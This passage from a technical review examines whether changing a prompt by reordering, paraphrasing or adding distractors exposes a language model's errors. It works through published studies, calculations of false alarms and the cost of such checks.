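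Retrieved passages are usually safer to shuffle because each can be read independently. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which answered the question, and varied that passage's position in the list. Accuracy was highest when the answering passage came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points, in the worst case to below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

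Search results normally appear in order of relevance, so shuffling them could remove a useful hint. Liu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the unhelpful passages and telling the models that the order was random, and they saw the same pattern.

*HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally made best use of text near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start. A checker therefore can't assume that any one position is safe, so shuffling the context several times makes more sense than reordering it once.

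### Combining answers from several orders

Combining the answers to shuffled prompts can also produce a better answer. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, do this for tasks in which a model ranks a list, such as sorting passages by relevance. Their method, permutation self-consistency, shuffles the list several times, has the model rank each version, and finds the ranking that is closest overall to the results. They measure closeness by the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders.

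Suppose the correct ranking is ABCD and three shuffles produce BACD, ACBD and ABDC. Each result has a different pair in the wrong order, so every pair is in the right order in at least two of the three results. The method returns ABCD, which the model never produced, because its total distance from the three results is 3, the lowest possible.

Tang and colleagues used 20 shuffles on three sorting tasks. These are the results for sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value, where 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance:

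| Model | Typical single run | Combined ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | 52.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.5 | 89.6 |

Across the sorting tasks, the combined ranking reliably beat the best of the 20 single runs. Five shuffles gave about two-thirds of the improvement of 20. Raising the temperature had little effect and sometimes made the results worse, which suggests that many of these mistakes came from the order of the list rather than from random sampling. On passage ranking, the method helped in 13 of 16 tests, but the average gains were only 0.4% to 5%, depending on the model.

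Tang and colleagues prove that the combined ranking converges on the correct ranking if every run gets some pairs right and ranks the remaining items at random. Shuffling makes mistakes caused by position roughly random, but it doesn't correct mistakes about the items. If a model ranks 3/5 as larger than 2/3 in every shuffle, the combined ranking will contain the same error.

### One irrelevant sentence

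Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added a single sentence to each of 100 easy problems from GSM8K. They called the result GSM-IC. One example changes like this:

- **Original:** Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years. How old is Jessica?
- **Added before the question:** Twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica.

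The answer is 24 either way. (The added sentence isn't entirely innocent. It implies that the father was 14 when Claire was born, which might make a careful reader wonder about the other numbers.)

Shi and colleagues tested Codex and GPT-3.5 with several styles of prompt. Of the problems the models solved in their original form with a basic prompt, no more than 18% were also solved with every added sentence. This is a strict test, because the full collection averages about 580 altered versions per problem. A model with a 4% chance of error on each version would get all of 40 independent versions right less than 20% of the time. Whether the added sentence shared names with the problem changed its effect on the models, but the size of the added number made little difference.

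Many of these errors also disappeared on resampling. With 20 samples per altered problem, at least one was correct for up to 99.7% of problems, depending on the prompt style. Such mistakes are not self-consistent errors, so a checker could find them by resampling, without perturbing the prompt.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added details that were harder to ignore. Each of their GSM-NoOp problems contains a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These clauses lowered the performance of every leading model tested, by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

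There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. People normally mention a detail because it matters, so an extra clause can make a problem ambiguous. If a question about picking fruit mentions that five pieces were unusually small, a solver may reasonably wonder whether to leave them out. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that irrelevant information leads children and adults to make mistakes, and few would take this as proof that people can't reason.

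The two studies also differ on how easily the weakness can be fixed. Shi and colleagues got better results by putting an irrelevant detail in the worked example, or by telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models still did poorly after seeing worked examples with similar distractions. This may be because the clauses they added seemed relevant, which made them harder to dismiss.

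Training seems to help models handle irrelevant details. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from graphs of the necessary steps, which let them control how much irrelevant material they added. The additions affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. But models trained on problems with strong distractions did better, even on problems unlike those in training. This suggests the weakness is less a fixed limit than a result of training on textbook problems that contain only what the solver needs.

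An added sentence can even help if its subject is related to the question. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top candidates included "love" and "football". After a sentence about the main language of Russia, they shifted to words such as "Spanish". The added sentence never mentioned Argentina, but it made clear that the answer should be the name of a language, much like the clarifications that Hou and colleagues add to ambiguous questions. Unrelated sentences and random tokens slightly lowered the score for the correct answer, except in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

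### Did the change reveal an error or cause one?

When a model's answer changes after a perturbation, the original answer may have been wrong, in which case the perturbation revealed an error. But the original may also have been right, in which case the perturbation caused an error the user would never have seen. Paraphrases can also cause such errors, but irrelevant details are a bigger problem because they usually make the task harder.

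Chen and colleagues' published percentages make it possible to count both outcomes for the 220 reordered maths problems:

| Model | Originally right | Wrong after reordering | Originally wrong | Right after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 207 | 21 | 13 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 190 | 23 | 30 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 177 | 45 | 43 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 148 | 52 | 72 | 18 |

Reordering spoiled 141 right answers and corrected 47 wrong ones. With GPT-4-turbo, 21 of the 22 changes between right and wrong would have been false alarms. Reordering may detect errors somewhat better than this, because these figures leave out any wrong answers that changed into different wrong answers. Chen and colleagues also searched for orders that made a model fail and drew on them when rewriting the problems, which favours changes from right to wrong.

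Three quantities determine how much a changed answer tells the checker. If e is the share of original answers that are wrong, b is the chance that a wrong answer changes and a is the chance that a right one does, then

Share of changed answers that were wrong = (e × b) / (e × b + (1 − e) × a)

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong and perturbing the prompt changes half of those. If a gentle perturbation also changes 5% of the right answers, about 53% of the changed answers were wrong. If a strong distractor changes 25% of the right answers, that share falls to 18%. This matters more for better models because more of their answers are right.

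Shuffling answer options is fairer, since the original order is usually no easier than any other. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report a strong correlation between a question set's error rate and its sensitivity to order, but this compares whole sets and doesn't show that the order-sensitive answers are the wrong ones. Their accuracy ranges allow a rough test of that. If the best and worst orders were chosen separately for each question, the difference between the two accuracies is the share of questions that GPT-4 could get either right or wrong. This table shows how often its answer in the original order was wrong:

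| Question set | Wrong, if reordering could change the grade | Wrong, if it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 38% | 3% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 45% | 7% |
| High school chemistry | 44% | 17% |
| Professional law | 49% | 29% |
| Abstract algebra | 43% | 43% |

On the two easiest sets, sensitivity to order was a useful warning of error, and stable answers were almost always right. On algebra, order sensitivity did not help identify wrong answers. Even on the two easiest sets, GPT-4's original answer to an order-sensitive question was more likely right than wrong, so such an answer is worth rechecking rather than rejecting automatically. In practice, a check would use only a few random shuffles, so it would miss some order-sensitive questions.

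These founding studies were designed to measure how robust models are, not to detect individual errors. Such calculations cannot replace measuring a detector's AUROC on questions with known answers.

The same reasoning suggests making the prompt easier instead of harder. If the answer changes after someone deletes an irrelevant sentence or moves the key passage to a better position, the new answer is more likely to be right than the original. But the checker has to know which sentence is irrelevant or which passage is key.

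### Is the change larger than chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested each model on 50 sets of 100 problems. The sets differed only in names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But if a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its best and worst scores over 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart by luck alone.

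Distribution-based perturbation analysis, introduced by Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, tests whether an edit has changed a model's answers by more than sampling noise would. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the original prompt k times and the edited prompt k times.
2. An embedding model measures the similarity of every pair of original answers, and of every original answer to every new one.
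3. A measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two collections of similarities. It is zero if they have the same distribution and at its largest if they don't overlap at all.
4. The test mixes all 2k answers together, splits them at random into two groups of k, and repeats steps 2 and 3. It does this many times to see how often a random split gives a divergence at least as large as the real one.

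The p-value is (1 + c) / (1 + B), where B is the number of random splits and c is the number of those splits whose divergence was at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

Suppose all four answers to the original prompt are "Sydney" and all four answers to the edited one are "Canberra". There are 70 ways to split eight answers into two ordered groups of four, and only two of them separate the cities completely. A test that compares all 70 splits would give a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. With three answers per prompt, the p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10, so even a complete change from one city to the other would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

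Testing many edits requires a stricter significance threshold, because each test has its own chance of a false alarm. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten edits, each test would need a p-value below 0.005, which takes at least six answers per prompt.

The 2024 paper assumes that the similarity scores themselves can be shuffled, but scores that share an answer are not independent of each other, so its p-values are less reliable. The later version of the procedure, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), shuffles the answers instead and recomputes the similarities, as in step 4 above.

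The 2024 paper applied the test to paraphrases. At a threshold of 0.05, 5% of paraphrases significantly changed GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 15% for GPT-4, 25% for Llama 3.1 8B and 33% for Gemma 2 9B. The GPT-3.5 result is what chance would give, since this threshold produces about 5% false alarms even when nothing has changed. The ranking of the models is uncertain because GPT-4's figure had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs.

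The 2025 paper divides edits into those that shouldn't change a medical recommendation, such as a new name for the patient, and those that should, such as a different cholesterol level. The second group serves as a control, because without it a model that gave everyone the same advice would look perfectly robust.

The test can miss a change in the answers because it compares the original answers with each other and with the new ones, but never compares the new answers with each other. If the original answers are half "Sydney" and half "Canberra" and the edit makes them all "Canberra", about half the pairs match in both comparisons. The test would then find almost no effect, although the edit made the model's answers consistent. The test also depends on the embedding model, which may treat two contradictory answers as similar because they share most of their words.

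Even a tiny p-value can't show which prompt produced the right answer, so the test addresses noise but not the possibility that changing the prompt caused an error.

### Evidence order in a 2026 test

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, measured how such edits affect probabilities instead of final answers. He tested GPT-4.1-mini and an older mini model from July 2024 on simulated scenarios with several possible states, where the correct probability of each state given the evidence (the posterior) is known exactly. He estimated the posterior from the probabilities that a model assigned to a fixed set of responses, using a calibration step fitted on other scenarios.

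For each edit, Dixon checked whether the estimate stayed within a margin set in advance. He used 24 scenarios and measured each one twice:

| Edit | GPT-4.1-mini, within margin | Older model, within margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | 70.8% | 81.3% |

Although the reordered prompts contained the same information, they moved the estimate out of the margin much more often than the paraphrases did. This may be because the models process text from left to right, so when the evidence comes first, they process it before the explanation of what the possible states mean.

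In a separate test on 12 scenarios, Dixon found that adding an irrelevant administrative sentence shifted the models' response probabilities by averages of 0.047 and 0.072 in total variation. Replacing one piece of evidence with a contradictory one shifted them by 0.174 and 0.258, and the estimate moved in the correct direction at least 95.8% of the time. The models' stability under paraphrasing therefore wasn't just a failure to respond to any change in the prompt.

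Repeating the same prompt would have revealed little, because in the main experiment variation between repeats accounted for less than 2% of the squared error in the estimated posteriors. The rest of the error was the same in every repeat.

The samples are small, the intervals around the distractor results are wide, and neither model was among the strongest of 2026. Dixon also moved the evidence as a block without shuffling the individual items, so the result is more about prompt layout than the order of facts. Still, someone who tested these scenarios only with paraphrases would have judged the estimates more stable than they were.

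## How often is a stable answer wrong, or an unstable answer right?

Suppose a checker tests 1,000 answers, 200 of which are wrong. It flags an answer as unstable if any paraphrase of the question gets a conflicting answer. If 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones are unstable, the results are:

| | Unstable (flagged) | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
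| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Wrong answers are four times as likely as right ones to be flagged as unstable, but right answers are four times as common, so half of the flagged answers are right. Of the 760 unflagged answers, 80 (10.5%) are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers.

### Counting the four cases in real answers

The results of Faghih and colleagues make the same count possible for real models. The table below treats an answer as unstable if different wordings of its question received different grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted). The counts follow from their percentages and are per 1,000 TruthfulQA questions:

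| Model | Right, stable | Right, unstable | Not right, stable | Not right, unstable | Flagged answers that were right | Unflagged answers that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 590 | 173 | 109 | 128 | 57% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 702 | 116 | 91 | 91 | 56% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B, without reasoning | 446 | 206 | 206 | 142 | 59% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 129 | 159 | 366 | 346 | 32% | 74% |

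For GPT-4.1 and both versions of Qwen, more than half of the flagged answers were right. For Llama 3 8B, unstable answers were right slightly more often than stable ones (32% versus 26%).

These counts probably overstate how many errors a checker would miss. "Not right" includes questions the model declined to answer, which made up 9.6% of GPT-4.1's replies, and a model that always declines isn't misleading anyone. The counts also compare grades instead of answers. If a model gives three different wrong dates to three wordings, all three are graded "incorrect" and the answer counts as stable, although a checker would see the conflict.

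The second problem, that a wrong answer can change without changing grade, is worst on hard questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini's grades varied for 44% of the questions it got right and 23% of the others. Many of its wrong answers probably changed to other answers with the same grade, so these figures are weak evidence that unstable answers are more often right. On GSM8K, two wordings of a problem led Llama 3 8B to different grades with probability 0.17 and to different numerical answers with probability 0.29. For GPT-4.1, the probabilities were 0.08 and 0.10.

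The published overall rate of conflicting grades for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA is 21%, but the separate rates published for right answers and other answers imply 30%. The table uses the separate rates, so it may overstate instability.

A less sensitive rule flags an answer only if its grade differs from the majority grade across the paraphrases. Under this rule, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate ranged from 3.1% on GSM8K to 13.9% on SimpleQA. In the main results, which exclude runs with reasoning, Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, had the highest mismatch rate (23.3%) and the highest share of paraphrase sets with conflicting grades (47.6%), both on mathematics. With reasoning, its mismatch rate on SimpleQA was 28.4%.

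Faghih and colleagues also report how often the majority overturned a right answer, and how often it corrected one that wasn't right:

| Question set | GPT-4.1, right answers overturned | GPT-4.1, others corrected | GPT-3.5, right answers overturned | GPT-3.5, others corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 11.3% | 7.2% | 41.5% | 1.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 5.8% | 13.5% | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| GSM8K | 1.9% | 22.4% | 6.9% | 36.7% |
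| MATH-500 | 4.4% | 12.5% | 21.5% | 13.8% |

The percentages in each pair apply to groups of very different sizes. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the original problems, so the majority overturned about 18 right answers per 1,000 problems and corrected about 13 wrong ones. On MATH-500, GPT-4.1 missed eight problems, so the 12.5% represents one problem.

Larger models were generally more stable, and long written reasoning usually helped too. For Qwen 3 32B, reasoning cut the mismatch rate from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA and from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500. But on SimpleQA, the rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. Reasoning can help a model work out a calculation, but it can't supply an obscure fact the model never learned, and it may give the model more ways to reach a guess.

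### Stable and right

GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly, but only 58.5% correctly in every wording. On SimpleQA, the figures were 38.3% and 25.0%. Faghih and colleagues treat the lower number as the model's reliable knowledge. This standard is strict because the score tends to fall as paraphrases are added. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly would get all nine wordings right only 63% of the time. A single bad paraphrase can also remove a question from the count.

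Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) ran the broadest study of the four cases, *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They tested 16 models from six families on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They mostly changed the prompt's structure and kept the question's wording. For example, they shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, and the order of six worked examples on TruthfulQA. They paraphrased the text only where a benchmark had no options or examples to shuffle, as with Wiki-FACTOR, which asks the model to choose the factual continuation of a Wikipedia passage. Each question had 10, 20 or 50 versions, depending on the benchmark.

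They measure ambiguity and self-consistency. Ambiguity is the share of questions in a benchmark for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different choices. (It doesn't measure whether the questions themselves are ambiguous.) Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt for a single question lead to the same choice. A question is prompt-agnostic for a model if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, and prompt-sensitive otherwise.

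Suppose a model chooses one option in 18 of 20 versions of a question and another option in the remaining two. Its self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the question counts as prompt-agnostic, although it still adds to the benchmark's ambiguity. With a 17 to 3 split, self-consistency is about 0.75 and the question counts as prompt-sensitive.

These are the results for four of the models, with the standard deviation of accuracy across prompt versions after each accuracy:

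| Model | Med-HALT, accuracy | Med-HALT, ambiguity | TruthfulQA, accuracy | TruthfulQA, ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% |
| Bloom 3B | 28.0% ± 1.4 | 70.1% | 25.6% ± 1.2 | 16.2% |
| OPT 30B | 28.3% ± 0.4 | 50.0% | 22.6% ± 0.9 | 23.4% |

On Med-HALT, ten of the 16 models changed their answers to more than half of the questions, but their accuracy barely changed. Llama 2 13B Chat changed its answer on about twice as many questions as Llama 3 8B Instruct, although the two had almost the same accuracy.

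A model that picks options mostly by their position would show the same pattern. Accuracies of 28% to 40% aren't far above guessing, so many of the right answers on Med-HALT were probably lucky guesses. Ganesh and colleagues found that models with accuracies of about 25% to 30% on Med-HALT and TruthfulQA were both right and consistent on only 15% to 20% of questions.

Stable answers from stronger models deserve more trust. Lunardi and colleagues compared their 34 models and found that, among those with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also tended to be more consistent across paraphrases (a correlation of 0.79). But a correlation between models doesn't show that any one model's stable answers are the right ones, which requires a comparison within that model. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's stable answers were right 84% of the time, compared with 76% for all its answers.

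### Stable and wrong

Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, however, Lunardi and colleagues found that the more consistent models tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51). They suggest that weak models may repeat the same answer because they have little understanding of the question.

The accuracy figures from Lunardi and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for some of the models. Falcon 7B Instruct, two versions of Bloom and EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct had the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. Two other models were within a point of them. Such close matches are unlikely unless each model gave the same option number to every question. Paraphrasing couldn't reveal this because the options stayed in their original order, but shuffling them would.

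Many stable errors come from models that do respond to the question. One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options, Llama 3 8B changed its answer, but Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, unlike the correct answer, amoxicillin. Both models got the standard version of the question wrong, but shuffling the options could detect only Llama 3 8B's error.

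Most errors on TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, were prompt-agnostic. In the table above, Llama 3 8B Instruct never changed its answer on 82.9% of the questions, and its average accuracy was 39.3%. It can therefore have been both stable and right on at most 39.3% of the questions, so it was stable and wrong on at least 43.6%, which is more than 70% of its errors.

The contrast with Med-HALT is partly due to the method. The TruthfulQA test reordered the worked examples, which leaves the question and its options unchanged, while the Med-HALT test shuffled the options, which moves the right answer. The number of prompt versions doesn't explain the difference, because TruthfulQA had 50 versions of each prompt and Med-HALT only 20, which should have made TruthfulQA look less stable. Nobody applied the same change to both benchmarks, so some of the stability on TruthfulQA may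 be due to a gentler perturbation.

#### Do detectors find errors or only instability?

If stable errors are common, a detector can do well at finding unstable answers and badly at finding wrong ones. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with four scores:

- the perplexity of the chosen answer, which measures how improbable the model finds its words
- the entropy across the options
- the similarity between the model's internal representations of the question with and without the answer
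- the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

For each of the 16 models, the study averaged each score separately over right and wrong answers, and then over stable (prompt-agnostic) and unstable (prompt-sensitive) ones. A Wilcoxon test checked whether the difference between the two averages tended to go in the same direction across models. Four scores and three benchmarks made 12 tests for each comparison. At the 0.05 threshold, 11 of the 12 tests found a difference between stable and unstable answers, but only six of the 12 found one between right and wrong answers. None of those six was on TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable.

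Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such techniques detect consistency and not correctness. The evidence supports a weaker claim, since half of the tests found a difference between right and wrong answers. A test of averages across 16 models is also weak evidence of how well a score separates individual right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the scores may have more predictive power than this test shows. They left out newer detectors, and none of the four scores comes from comparing answers to paraphrases. But a check that compares answers across prompts measures consistency even more directly than these scores do, so it has the same problem.

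#### Where prompt-agnostic errors come from

*Hallucination-R1* lists biased or incomplete training data and outdated knowledge among the causes of factual errors. It separates these errors from cases where a model answers the original question correctly but fails on a paraphrase. As an example of outdated knowledge, a model whose training data ends before an election will name the previous officeholder however the question is worded.

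Other prompt-agnostic errors seem to come from a popular version of the facts. One TruthfulQA question asks who was the first person to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks. The correct answer is Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months before Parks, but the Parks story is much more common online. Ganesh and colleagues offer similar explanations for medical errors. The same model attributed a girl's symptoms to Gaucher disease when the correct diagnosis was Fanconi anaemia, which is even rarer. It missed signs specific to Fanconi anaemia, such as absent forearm bones. Ganesh and colleagues based these explanations on web searches they made after seeing the errors, and did not check the models' training data.

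A faithful paraphrase is about the same fact, so it is likely to trigger the same false association. "Who refused to give up her seat before Rosa Parks did?" might get the right answer, but it adds information that the original question lacks, and only someone who already doubted the Parks answer would think to ask it. Adding more paraphrases can make the false answer look better supported.

This sets a minimum number of missed errors. In the opening example, the checker missed 80 wrong answers. If 60 of those would stay the same under any faithful rewording, even unlimited paraphrases could catch only 20 more, and they would also flag more right answers.

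Some stable errors come from faults in the benchmark. Med-HALT includes questions about images that it doesn't provide, and rewording the questions can't supply the missing information. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost a mark for naming Richard Feynman and Enrico Fermi as Nobel-winning physicists from America. Fermi was born in Italy but became a US citizen, so the answer is at least arguable.

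Outside information can stop a model from consistently giving the same wrong answer. Ganesh and colleagues gave models Wikipedia documents that a search program had retrieved using the wording of the prompt. Overall, this increased the number of stable, correct answers, but it also made many stable errors unstable because different paraphrases retrieved different documents. For example, without retrieval, one model mostly gave 1992 as the year a bar owner called Tarracino retired. With retrieval, it gave the correct year, 1989, but only when the paraphrase retrieved the right document, so its self-consistency on that question fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

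Ganesh and colleagues present the added inconsistency as a drawback of retrieval, and it is one when a model must give a single reliable answer. But it can help someone checking an answer, because an error that varies is easier to notice than one that doesn't. Retrieval can also make right answers vary. In another of their examples, a model that had consistently chosen the correct answer began to make mistakes when some paraphrases retrieved unrelated documents.

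### Unstable and right

Ganesh and colleagues argue that a right answer that depends on the prompt deserves the same caution as a wrong one, and they count both as "randomness". When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose either animal depending on the order of the worked examples. The standard order happened to produce the right choice, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the model knows hares are faster.

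That reasoning makes sense for evaluating the model. For someone checking a single answer, though, "the hare" is true whatever else the model might have said, so the instability is a false alarm. The GPT-4.1 figures suggest that false alarms can outnumber correct ones.

Some of these answers may be right only because the model saw the exact wording of the benchmark question during training. Lunardi and colleagues found that 28 of their 34 models scored worse on paraphrased versions of MMLU than on the original and one scored better, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. They suspect that models have memorised older benchmarks, but the correlation between a benchmark's age and the number of models that did worse was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant. Flaws in their unfiltered paraphrases could also explain part of the drop in scores.

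Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation can't explain why a model sometimes fails on the original wording but succeeds on a paraphrase. Ordinary users' questions are also less likely than benchmark questions to appear word for word in the training data, so memorisation should cause fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

#### Could faulty grading create the instability?

A right answer can also look unstable because the grader doesn't accept a different wording of it. If the expected answer is "car" and a paraphrased prompt leads the model to write "automobile", an exact-match grader will mark it wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that grading errors like this cause much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark that varied the instructions and answer format but not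 the question's content.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, when it was graded on the option it gave the highest probability. When another language model read and graded Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

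This is strong evidence that poor grading can produce huge swings in accuracy. It is much weaker evidence that individual answers are stable, because average accuracy can stay the same while gains and losses cancel out. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. These are the shares of questions for which every template led to the same grade:

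| Benchmark | Model | Same grade under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% |
| All six | – | 73% |

When humans graded the answers, 27% of the questions changed grade at least once across templates, even though the question itself stayed the same. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, almost half did. Hua and colleagues nevertheless read their results as proof that templates have minimal impact.

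The objection affects the three studies of instability to different degrees. Faghih and colleagues graded answers most carefully. They used four language models to judge answers to factual questions and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed, including both of the stronger ones. They treated equivalent mathematical forms, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer. They also applied the same criteria to every wording, so a grader that fails to recognise synonyms is unlikely to explain most of their results.

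Lunardi and colleagues took the most probable option number as the model's answer, and Ganesh and colleagues also chose options by probability. Hua and colleagues criticise similar methods. But the largest swings in the Gemma test came from templates that changed the instructions and the answer format, and paraphrasing a question or shuffling its options changes neither. Grading by probability may still misjudge what the model would have written, particularly for the weaker models.

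Flawed paraphrases distort strong models' mismatch rates on mathematics more than grading does. When Faghih and colleagues used GPT-5 as a second judge of the GSM8K paraphrases, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.09% to 1.98% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.66% to 1.35%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 12.7%. Because about half of GPT-4.1-mini's mismatches disappeared, their conclusion that stricter filtering leaves the findings unchanged holds better for the weaker models.

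### Unstable and wrong

On Med-HALT, Ganesh and colleagues found that most of the unstable answers they examined were numerical. For example, when asked how many lobes are needed to form a permanent tooth, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the order of the options. The check is meant to find errors like these. Numbers are easy to compare, so a checker could spot such conflicts reliably. On TruthfulQA, most unstable answers were to questions that needed clarification or had an unusual correct answer, such as "I have no comment".

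Finding an unstable error doesn't reveal the right answer. Of every 1,000 TruthfulQA questions, GPT-4.1's original answer wasn't right for 237, and the results of Faghih and colleagues show what the paraphrases added:

| GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA | Per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Original answer not right | 237 |
| Grades differ between wordings | 128 |
| At least one paraphrase gets a right answer | 106 |
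| The majority of paraphrases get a right answer | 32 |

When GPT-4.1's grades conflicted, the set usually included a right answer, but the majority answer was rarely right. A majority vote would recover fewer than a third of the right answers that the paraphrases had produced.

Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to at least one wording of a question as evidence that the model has the knowledge, even if it fails to retrieve it consistently. GPT-4.1 answered 85.7% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly on at least one wording, and 58.5% on every wording. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model writes its own answer, because there are so many possible answers. For example, a model guessing the capital of France could name any of thousands of cities.

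The argument is weaker for questions with only a few plausible answers. If a model is choosing among ten possible years and picks the right one 10% of the time, it has a 61% chance of being right at least once in nine independent tries. Nine tries also create more chances for a grader to mark a wrong answer as right, or for a paraphrase to give away part of the answer. So the 85.7% is better read as an upper limit on what rewording could recover than as a measure of what GPT-4.1 knows.

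## What does the check cost, and what is done with its result?

Checking an answer with k paraphrases takes one call to write them, k calls to confirm that they keep the question's meaning, k calls to answer them and k calls to compare the new answers with the original one. That is 3k + 1 calls, while resampling with comparisons takes 2k. With five paraphrases, about where the results of SAC3 and SPUQ levelled off, the counts are:

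| Step | Paraphrases | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Write the paraphrases | 1 | 0 |
| Confirm their meaning | 5 | 0 |
| Answer | 5 | 5 |
| Compare answers | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

### Ways to save calls

A checker can batch the work by asking the judge about all five paraphrases in one call and all five answers in another. It can store paraphrases of questions that come up often. It can also give the judging to a smaller model. Suppose a call to the smaller model costs a tenth as much as a call to the main one. The table shows the cost of each option, in calls to the main model:

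| Setup | Paraphrases | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 16 | 10 |
| Batched judging | 8 | 6 |
| Stored paraphrases | 10 | 10 |
| Smaller model for judging | 7 | 5.5 |
| Stored paraphrases and smaller model | 5.5 | 5.5 |

With stored paraphrases, the two methods cost the same. But storage only helps when questions repeat, and most questions to a general chatbot don't.

The five answers need separate prompts, because a model that saw all the paraphrases together could copy its first answer into the rest, making their agreement meaningless. Saving money on the judge can also make the check less reliable, since the way a method compares answers can matter as much as its choice of prompts.

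Calls also differ in length. A judge's verdict may be a single word, while a model that reasons at length may write thousands of tokens per answer. For such a model, generating the five answers takes nearly all of the compute in either method, so paraphrasing uses little more than resampling. Paraphrasing is still slower, because the checker has to write and confirm the paraphrases before the model can answer them. Writing them took most of the running time in Xin and colleagues' conformal method.

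### Paraphrasing only what resampling has passed

A staged check first resamples every answer and flags those that vary. It then paraphrases only the questions whose answers stayed the same, because an answer that varies under resampling is already suspect and there is less need to paraphrase its question.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Resampling flags 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Paraphrasing is then applied only to the 800 answers that pass, and it flags 40 of the 100 wrong answers and 70 of the 700 right ones. This staged check uses 22,800 calls, compared with 26,000 for running both methods on every answer. Of the answers flagged in the second stage, 36% are wrong, compared with 50% in the first, because errors are rarer among the answers that reach the second stage.

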